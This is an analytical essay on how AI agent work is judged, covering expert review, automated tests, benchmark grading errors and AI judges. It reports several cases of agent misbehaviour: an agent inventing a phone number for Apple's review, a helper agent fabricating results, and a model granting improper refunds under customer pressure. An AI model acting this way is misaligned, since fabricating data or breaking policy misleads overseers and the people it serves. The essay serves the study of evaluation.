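Meckel could fill in his tables because recent wars had produced plenty of statistics about modern rifles. People who study future wars often have no comparable data. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work in the U.S. Naval War College's wargaming department, argue that more technology does not necessarily make a wargame more rigorous. To simulate a large future war, programmers have to make assumptions about untested weapons and about how an enemy would use thousands of ships, aircraft and satellites. Many of those assumptions are deep in the code, where players and analysts are unlikely to question them.

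Suppose players in a wargame need to know whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile attack. Compton and colleagues say that people can debate and adjust a human adjudicator's reasoning but often accept a computer's answer without question because it looks precise. Players may also start trying to beat the program instead of thinking about the enemy.

The three authors still see a use for models. At their college, experts meet before a game to agree on the probabilities of common engagements, and the adjudicators look these up during play. Models could help estimate these probabilities and work out which sensors can detect which forces, since detection depends mostly on physics. But people should still make the final ruling.

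Their criticism applies more strongly to a huge simulation than to short published rules like the CSIS team's, which outsiders can read and dispute. A human ruling is open to debate only if the adjudicator gives the real reasons for it. Their point about data is harder to answer. When there are no past cases, a table of results is mostly an expert's opinion written down before anyone has seen the move, whereas an umpire gives an opinion after seeing it.

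This timing is the main advantage of an expert judge on an open-ended task. Suppose Lena Fischer's agent finds a Friday flight on the airline from Lisbon to Gothenburg, and she agrees to take it and continue to Oslo by train. A program that checks for a booking to Oslo will fail the run. A judge who had not thought of Gothenburg beforehand can still see that she agreed, that the policy allows the flight and that she will reach the wedding in time.

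Prussian officers had a similar reason to prefer free games. Their army was adopting what it later called mission tactics, in which a commander sets the objective and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. An officer could even disobey an order if circumstances had changed and disobeying served his superior's purpose. An umpire could not assess him by checking whether he had followed a standard procedure.

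The argument depends on experts recognising good work when it is unfamiliar, and they may not. A judge might mistake an unusual solution for an error, particularly if it differs from how the judge would have done the task. Experts can also miss possibilities that nobody shows them. In a wargame, for example, an umpire can recognise a surprising move only if a player makes it. Admiral Chester Nimitz said that players in the Naval War College's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

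Even researchers who automate the scoring of open-ended work often need experts to check the scores. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, scores agents' work with rubrics but uses expert criticisms as the gold standard for checking the results.

### An app and a false phone number

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (May 2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues make a similar case for testing AI agents on long, messy tasks and having people study what happened. They argue that benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability because developers can train models on any task precise enough for a program to score. Benchmarks can also understate it, for instance when an otherwise capable agent gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated visitors.

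They describe open-world evaluations using five loose criteria:

- The agent works in the real world, not in a sandbox.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is one task, or only a few.
- People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle.
- Evaluators rely mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs, not on an average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five criteria. The paper includes an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had AI agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The experiment met every criterion but one, because the agents worked in a sandbox.

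Only the last criterion concerns adjudication, and a real-world task can still have a simple test for success. In the first experiment of their CRUX project (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent would succeed if the app appeared in the store, and needing human help fewer times counted as better performance.

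The team ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. The agent had a virtual Mac and its own email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts. In 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only about $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied.

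The agent therefore passed, but that result omits the five times people stepped in and the flaws in the app and its store listing. The team blamed four interventions on Apple's requirements or problems with its own setup, and counted only one against the agent, which had failed to find login details it had already received. Another team might have counted differently. The app's sound switch did not work, and a screenshot in the store listing had obvious formatting errors.

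The most serious problem was that the agent made up a phone number when Apple asked for one, instead of asking the team for the real one. Apple's review did not catch this, and the team noticed it only in a later round of log reading. Kapoor and colleagues think the agent may have invented the number because they had told it that it was being evaluated.

The agent passed by publishing the app, which showed that an agent could get through almost the whole process. That was enough for the team to warn Apple about automated spam four weeks before releasing its results. The invented number, found by reading the logs, showed that an agent that completes the task may still need close supervision.

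### Researchers review an agent's version of their work

A later CRUX study relied much more heavily on expert judgement, because research has no equivalent of an app appearing in a store. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors review what the agents wrote. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

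The researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, written partly at the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

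Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra computing power for experiments. David Africa of the AI Security Institute wrote the review of the personality paper, and Nguyen wrote the review of the paper on tables. They used a conference review form, with these results:

| | Personality paper (Africa) | Tables paper (Nguyen) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
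| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |

Under a simple rule, NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without a review because they exceeded its nine-page limit. The two reviewers reached the same verdict, but they also explained what was wrong with the research, which a page count could not have shown.

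Nguyen's agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen knew from experience that those signals fail, so he accepted the result but rejected the conclusion as "proof by example". He also recognised that the detection method the agent recommended was either a copy of one published method or a part of another. Africa noticed that the other agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make control over the trait look better than it was.

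Training a model on certain harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. The agent found that a model could pick up the style of such answers without the wider bad behaviour, which Africa had not expected. He knew of no public paper with this result and called it significant, though only because it went against expectations. A scoring rule written beforehand would probably not have included a check for it. The example supports the idea that experts can recognise good work nobody foresaw, but only modestly, because the finding was a side result in a paper Africa rejected.

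The reviewers judged the finished papers, while other members of the team read the logs to find out why the agents had failed. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring problems:

- The agents misjudged how good a publishable paper has to be.
- They answered criticism with caveats instead of better experiments.
- They did not start again when an approach failed.
- They managed their time and money badly.
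- They gradually lost track of their instructions.

For example, the agent on the personality question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The logs also contained favourable evidence. The agents fixed most technical faults themselves, ran hundreds of experiments and dropped attractive claims that the results contradicted. The team found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results, but the main agent had caught all five before the final draft.

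An adjudicator can correctly reject a piece of work and still be wrong about why it failed. Some members of the team thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they reasoned badly or became stuck on an early idea.

### Objections and replies

Such studies are open to criticism because they are tiny. Kapoor and colleagues reply that they want to know what agents can do under favourable conditions, not how well they do on average. This is a good defence of the app experiment, because a single success proves that the task is possible. It is a weaker defence of the research study, because two failures cannot show that agents are incapable of the work.

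Kirgis and colleagues also checked whether OpenClaw, the software around the model, was causing the problems. They repeated the tables task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw most of the same problems. This makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but the study covers only two research questions and models from mid-2026.

The samples are small partly because each evaluation takes a lot of money or expert time. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000. A shadow evaluation needs days of work from experts on the exact question, which is why the team could study only two papers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluators can try something new quickly because they don't have to build a large set of tasks first. However, each additional result still takes a lot of money or expert time.

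The verdict also depends on the judge. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own ideas about how to answer the questions and were coauthors of the study. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper". That may be fair, but a reviewer might also write it about a good paper that took a different approach. The study's core team had leanings too, as some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Wargamers have the same worry about umpires, and the analyst Stephen Downes-Martin has argued that umpires are effectively players in the game.

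Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases but reply that the papers were clearly poor. They released the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others can check. Before the runs, they also asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30 per cent chance of a paper that the reviewers would at least weakly accept. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely problems expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix. This did not happen, so the team reported at least one result that was better for the agents than most of its members had expected. A stronger check would be to have outside experts review the agents' papers alongside the originals without knowing which were which.

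Blind review also has problems. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as reviewers partly because ordinary reviewers may have only a few hours and know little about the exact question. They accepted a greater risk of bias to get reviewers who knew the subject well.

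Log reading also has a limit, because nobody can closely read the whole record of a long task, which can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). The invented phone number shows how easily a team can miss something. Kapoor and colleagues released their logs so others could look for what they had missed.

Proponents of open-world evaluations largely concede that these evaluations are poor at comparing agents. Chance differences between runs may be larger than the difference between two models, and the internet changes from one test to the next. An agent that builds an app next year may find instructions online that did not exist this year. Proponents therefore recommend open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, not a replacement.

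Shadow evaluations avoid the problem of published answers by using a new unpublished paper each time. But the new question may be easier or harder than the last one, and its reviewers may be more or less strict. If an agent scores 2 out of 6 this year and another scores 4 on a different paper next year, the rise could come from the agent, the question or the reviewers. Reusing the old question does not solve this, because a later agent may find the answer once the original paper is public, as the personality paper now is.

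## How far automated scores depart from expert verdicts

Several groups have scored the same work with both fixed rules and experts, and found that the rules were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In software, reviewers rejected about half of the work that had passed automated tests. In web browsing, experts accepted a good deal of work that had failed automated checks.

### Patches that maintainers would refuse

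In March 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, published the most careful comparison in software. It used SWE-bench Verified, the 500 SWE-bench tasks kept after the 2024 review. The hidden tests check whether an agent's proposed change to the code (a patch) works, whereas a project's maintainers decide whether to merge the patch into the official code.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR did not tell them who had written the patches, and asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had prompted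 the agents to write proper ones. METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected any patch that failed the automated grader.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged for the same tasks. The maintainers accepted only about 68 per cent of these. METR treated this as the highest rate that good work could be expected to reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

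If a model's patches pass the tests on 70 per cent of issues and maintainers accept 34 per cent, the raw gap is 36 points. The adjustment accounts for maintainers accepting only 68 per cent of human patches. Dividing 34 by 0.68 raises the maintainer score to 50. The test score stays at 70 because every human patch passes the tests, so the adjusted gap is 20 points. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even on the adjusted figures, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed.

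The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches did not properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches had not fixed the problem. In many cases where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus produced patches whose only fault was poor code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

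A patch that leaves the bug in place is a false pass by any standard, but one that works and ignores naming conventions is a false pass only if the score is supposed to predict merging. METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code, since they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. It warns against assuming that an agent with a score of 60 per cent can resolve 60 per cent of real issues.

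METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, applied a stricter standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Only one of these got the core function wrong, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of the four, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers had spent on the tasks. The patches would have looked somewhat better if the researchers had ignored missing tests, as the later study did.

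The March study also has limits. The issues were old, and the maintainers could not run the automatic checks they normally rely on. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest is a harder project or its reviewer was stricter. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time than the test scores, but it considers this weak evidence. Most of the difference disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

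The evidence for the size of the gap is stronger. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' verdicts.

### Bugs that the tests miss

Maintainers' preferences cannot explain the whole gap, because some passing patches do not work. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They looked for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They also had language models write plausible but wrong patches that the tests accepted, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (about 20 per cent) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which dropped it to fifth place.

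One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches passed without converting it. They fail if the password is stored as a number.

Stronger tests can be wrong too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 Django patches that the new tests had already sorted. The added tests had removed many false passes, but 8 of the 60 patches they rejected were correct. In seven of these cases, the test required a detail that the problem report never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. Of the 30 patches that the new tests accepted, 3 were wrong.

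Tests do much better on small, fully specified problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that reviewers rejected only four of 216 short-program patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution. A short program has few requirements beyond the right output, which a test can check directly.

### Correct work that the checks reject

Automated checks on web tasks mostly make the opposite error. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories from agents that used four language models on five benchmarks. The tasks ranged from online shopping to updating records in office software. Six experts in web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and decided whether each run had succeeded.

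The experts agreed with 83.8 per cent of the passes given by the benchmarks' own rules, but the rules passed only 55.9 per cent of the runs that the experts counted as successes. In one example, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park".

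The rules did not treat all agents equally. These are the success rates, in per cent, that Lù and colleagues report for WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of ordinary websites:

| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.0 |

On WebArena, the experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, while the rules scored it four points below. The same reversal occurred on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks. Each agent's WebArena percentage is based on about 78 tasks, so Qwen's lead under the rules is only about three tasks and could be luck. GPT-4o's 16.7-point drop under the rules is much harder to attribute to chance. Answer style may explain why the agents' losses were uneven, since an agent that tends to answer in full sentences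 will fail exact matching more often than one that gives only the answer.

A later audit seems to show a much smaller problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7 per cent of the runs, the agent had done the task but the check had missed it. In another 4.7 per cent, the task was impossible as set. One such task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

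The two results are compatible because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose experts would pass 30 of 100 runs. A rule with Lù and colleagues' error rates would pass about 17 of those 30 and another 3 that the experts would fail. It would miss 13 of the 30 successes, or nearly half, but only 13 of its 80 fail verdicts, or 16 per cent, would be wrong, because most runs are failures. The studies are not independent, since Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 runs from the earlier collection.

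Their results also differ a lot between benchmarks. On WebArena, which often matches text, 5 of 23 fail verdicts were wrong. On OSWorld, which inspects the final state of a computer, 8 of 57 were wrong, mostly because the agent had found another valid way to do the task. On WorkArena, which looks up particular fields in a business database, the auditors found no wrong verdicts in 24. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a form-filling task has one correct record and a check for that record will rarely fail good work.

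### Errors that appear when agents improve

CORE-Bench's automated check looked sound for a year before it failed. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Nicholas Carlini ran an agent on it and noticed that several answers marked wrong looked correct. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the agent's score had risen from 78 to 95 per cent after people checked its answers by hand.

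Some of the errors came from how the accepted range for each number was set. The benchmark's developers ran each paper's code three times and used the variation between runs to calculate a 95 per cent prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run. If the three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as wrong. Other errors came from vague questions, which the agent had read in a reasonable way that the developers had not expected. The developers marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

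When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20 per cent and rarely got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Kapoor concludes that people should check the last unsolved tasks by hand, since many remain unsolved only because of a grading bug. This is good advice, but it can bias a comparison if evaluators regrade only the leading agent's failures, because that agent's score can only rise while its rivals' scores stay uncorrected. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard sensibly lists the agent at 77.78 per cent, with the manually checked figure of 95.5 per cent in brackets.

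τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by Yao and colleagues, has 50 airline tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of 13 models on these tasks and judged 25 of the tasks faulty. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading code.

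A wrong answer key can cause both kinds of error at once. In several tasks, the expected answer is to cancel a booking that the policy forbids the agent to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails and one that breaks it can pass.

Kirgis and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeds on all of five attempts. The average across the models was 20.8 per cent on the full set and 40.0 per cent after they removed the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half the set. They did not regrade the removed tasks, so the second figure is a score on a different test. The agents must have averaged only about 1.6 per cent on the faulty half ((40.0 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 20.8), and removing half the tasks nearly doubles any score if agents almost never pass them. The researchers had also used very low success rates as a clue to what a faulty task looks like, so some rise was likely from the start. The finding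 that half the tasks were faulty is stronger evidence than the near-doubling of the score.

The records also showed failures that were not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

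### Why the direction differs

A check passes bad work when it covers only part of what the expert wants, as the password test did, and rejects good work when it requires something the expert doesn't care about, such as the exact words of an answer.

Many checks do both, like the one that looks only for a booking to Oslo in Lena Fischer's case. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the programs that score 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for agents that use computers. The auditors found 27 programs that accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. One of them scores a list of genes but counts only the correct ones, so an agent can add any number of wrong genes without lowering its score.

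SWE-bench Verified has both faults as well. The tests that accepted the 25 faulty password patches belong to the same benchmark that OpenAI criticised in February 2026 for rejecting good ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

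- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working solution with a different name fails.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case the original programmer had fixed three problems together, and the agent learned about only one of them.
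- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent fault rate applies to tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500, though the tasks OpenAI did not audit may also have faults.

This seems to contradict METR, whose maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests and found valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. METR had not chosen those patches at random, and they came from three projects. The maintainers' standard was also higher. They rejected a third of the human patches that had already been merged, so they were unlikely to accept many that failed the tests, even if some fixed the problem.

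OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they check too little. Programmers wrote most such tests to check one particular change to their own project and had no reason to make them fair to other solutions.

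According to *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, people who contribute tasks may also design the scoring to keep pass rates low, to the point where an expert's correct solution would fail. *FrontierPhysics* asked each contributor to read the agents' runs and explain why they had failed. This turned up 9 wrongly failed runs out of 168.

### What the errors do to a score

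Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good runs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. If p is the agent's true success rate, then

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts good runs that pass, and the second counts false passes. For example, a grader with a specificity of 0.95 might score two agents. Agent A succeeds half the time, but often in unexpected ways, so the grader's sensitivity to its good runs is only 0.80. Agent B succeeds 45 per cent of the time, in expected ways, so the grader's sensitivity is 0.95.

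- Agent A: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.425
- Agent B: 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.455

The worse agent comes out ahead, and running more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

If the grader had the same sensitivity and specificity for both agents, the order would survive. The formula can be rearranged as

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

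The measured pass rate rises linearly with the true pass rate p as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the slope is 0.75, so a true difference of ten points between two agents shows up as 7.5. A grader can therefore be quite inaccurate and still rank agents correctly, if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for all of them.

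The web results suggest that this condition often fails. If specificity on WebArena was 0.95 for both agents, the success rates imply that the rules passed about 54 per cent of GPT-4o's good runs and 79 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's. A lower assumed specificity reduces both figures but leaves a similar difference.

Training data can cause the same imbalance in software. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. An equally good programmer who had never seen those notes would probably have failed. The strict test therefore passes a larger share of correct solutions from the model that has seen the answer.

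The formula also explains why CORE-Bench's errors went unnoticed. Suppose its grader had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 (the real values are unknown). An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent would score 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20, which is correct because the false passes and false fails cancel out. An agent with a true rate of 95 per cent would score only 76 per cent. As agents improve, the grader has fewer bad runs to pass by mistake and more good runs to fail by mistake, so a grader that was accurate on average for weak agents underrates strong ones.

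Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate p from the acceptance rate. METR does this for the maintainers by assuming that all the merged human patches were good, which makes the maintainers' sensitivity 0.68, and that maintainers never accept a bad patch, which makes their specificity 1. An acceptance rate of 34 per cent then gives p = 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 0.50.

If maintainers accept one bad patch in ten, the equation becomes 0.34 = 0.68p + 0.10(1 − p), and p falls to about 0.41. METR's adjustment would then overstate the models' performance, and the true gap would be wider than 24 points. But some maintainers may have recognised the human patches as code already in their project. In that case 68 per cent is too high for a fair comparison, and the adjustment understates the models' performance.

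### Whether experts deserve to be the standard

All these comparisons treat the expert's verdict as correct, which is questionable for a group that rejects a third of the patches its own projects have merged. Other experts are more consistent, but they still disagree. In Lù and colleagues' study, a second annotator agreed with the first on 89.3 per cent of verdicts, though this covers only one agent on one benchmark. Researchers at Amazon also reviewed the τ-bench airline tasks and flagged 24 as faulty. They agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks, a kappa of about 0.64.

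Dong and colleagues had two groups separately review 104 of their 150 runs. One group thought 20.2 per cent of the fail verdicts were wrong and the other 13.5 per cent, and agreement between the groups was 0.59 by kappa. These runs were harder than average because they included every case on which two AI judges had disagreed, but a benchmark's estimated error rate evidently depends on who audits it.

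Some of this disagreement comes from ambiguity in the tasks. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe an agent that is asked to book a restaurant table through the website Resy but books it through OpenTable instead. Some people would be satisfied and others would not, and more expertise in web agents would not settle the question. For such cases, Rosset and colleagues assume that users care mainly about getting the table, which makes the verdicts more consistent but may not be true of every user.

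Other disputes can be settled without relying on anyone's authority. If a patch fails when the password is a number, anybody can run it and see. The *Veritas* audit counted a scoring program as faulty only after it gave the wrong verdict on an actual answer. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* changed a patch's label from correct to wrong only when the official fix handled a specific input that the patch did not. Where such a demonstration is possible, it is a better standard than an expert's opinion, though an expert is still useful for thinking of the input to test.

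Maintainers have to judge whether a patch is clear enough to merge, because no demonstration can settle it. They will have to work with the code, so their opinion comes close to defining success. Since their judgments are inconsistent, it makes sense to ask more than one of them about each patch. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but divided the patches between them, so its study cannot show how often two maintainers of the same project disagree.

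The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 per cent. They rated around 85 per cent of the human patches at 80 or higher, which suggests that many of their refusals were about finishing touches. When METR repeated its comparison and counted any patch rated above 80 as a success, the unadjusted gap between the tests and the maintainers shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Reviewers' fussiness over details therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the gap.

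## Whether an AI judge can replace a human expert

Few developers can afford to have an expert check everything an agent produces. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) could afford to have investment bankers check agents' work on only 24 of a benchmark's 100 banking tasks. Two bankers and a senior reviewer worked through 2,464 criteria. An AI judge can score the same 24 tasks for about $10, which helps explain why most evaluations that use a judge now use an AI one.

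### How an AI judge scores agent work

The evaluator gives the judge the task, some record of what the agent did and instructions for scoring. The agent's final answer may be enough for a question with a short reply, but for longer work the judge may also need the trajectory and the finished files. A direct judge receives everything in one request. An agentic judge uses tools to search the trajectory, open files or run calculations, and chooses what to look at.

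In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds. They told each agentic judge where to find the trajectory, required it to open at least one screenshot and forbade guessing. The judge had to reply with a verdict of success or failure, one to three sentences of reasoning, its confidence and, if the verdict was failure, the type of mistake.

A single verdict on a long task leaves a lot to the judge, so many evaluators split the standard into small yes-or-no criteria. In the banking study, experts had written between 67 and 128 of them for each task. One criterion might ask whether a company's value is within 5 per cent of a stated figure, and another whether the slides use the right fonts. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, turn the answers into a score with a simple formula:

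S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Each w is the criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 100. The run passes if S reaches a threshold. A program can decide some criteria by exact match while an AI judge decides the rest.

Suppose the airline gives 40 points for getting Lena Fischer's consent, 30 for getting her to Oslo in time, 20 for offering only what the policy allows and 10 for stating the price correctly. The run in which the agent rebooked her without asking scores 60. Even though the judge has scored every item correctly, that run passes if the threshold is 60 and fails if it is 80, so whoever sets the weights and the threshold decides which failures are acceptable.

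### Mistakes that are hard to see on a screen

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with programs that run fixed checks on desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. The judge and the programs used the same checklists to score finished runs of 120 tasks, and people scored the same runs. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each checklist item. It then looked at the screenshots from those steps and could ask for more. The programs read the state of the software directly.

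The programs matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the programs agreed with the human 97.3 per cent of the time and the judge 92.2 per cent. It is wider for whole tasks because a task succeeds only if every item passes, and tasks in this benchmark have about seven items on average. If the judge's errors fell at random and every error changed the verdict, it would match the human on only 57 per cent of tasks (0.922⁷). It matched on 79 per cent, probably because its errors clustered in the same tasks and some fell on runs that would have failed anyway.

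Wei and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the screenshots. For example, an agent may type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The results look nearly identical on screen, but a program that reads the cells can distinguish them.

The comparison favours the programs in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that had a criterion no program could reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. They had also debugged the programs, which had previously agreed with people on only 85.2 per cent of tasks, about six points more than the judge.

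An AI evaluator also helped debug the programs. It disagreed with them on 159 of 450 practice tasks, and the programs were wrong in 76 of these cases. Wei and colleagues' system then repaired 68 of the 76. An AI evaluator can therefore expose many errors in fixed checks, even if the checks are more accurate overall.

AgentHorizon tests whether a judge can tell a correct run from one that competently completed a slightly different task. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Lù and colleagues then swapped the recordings within each pair, so each recording appeared with an instruction it did not satisfy. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, colouring it correctly and exporting the file.

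The benchmark has 1,373 combinations of instruction and recording, of which 523 are correct. The median recording has 121 steps. Lù and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's sensitivity (good runs passed) and specificity (bad runs failed). A judge that gives every run the same verdict scores 50 per cent. These are some of the results for agentic judges on the 528 hardest items, in per cent:

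| Judge | Good runs passed | Bad runs failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.2 | 61.1 | 52.2 |

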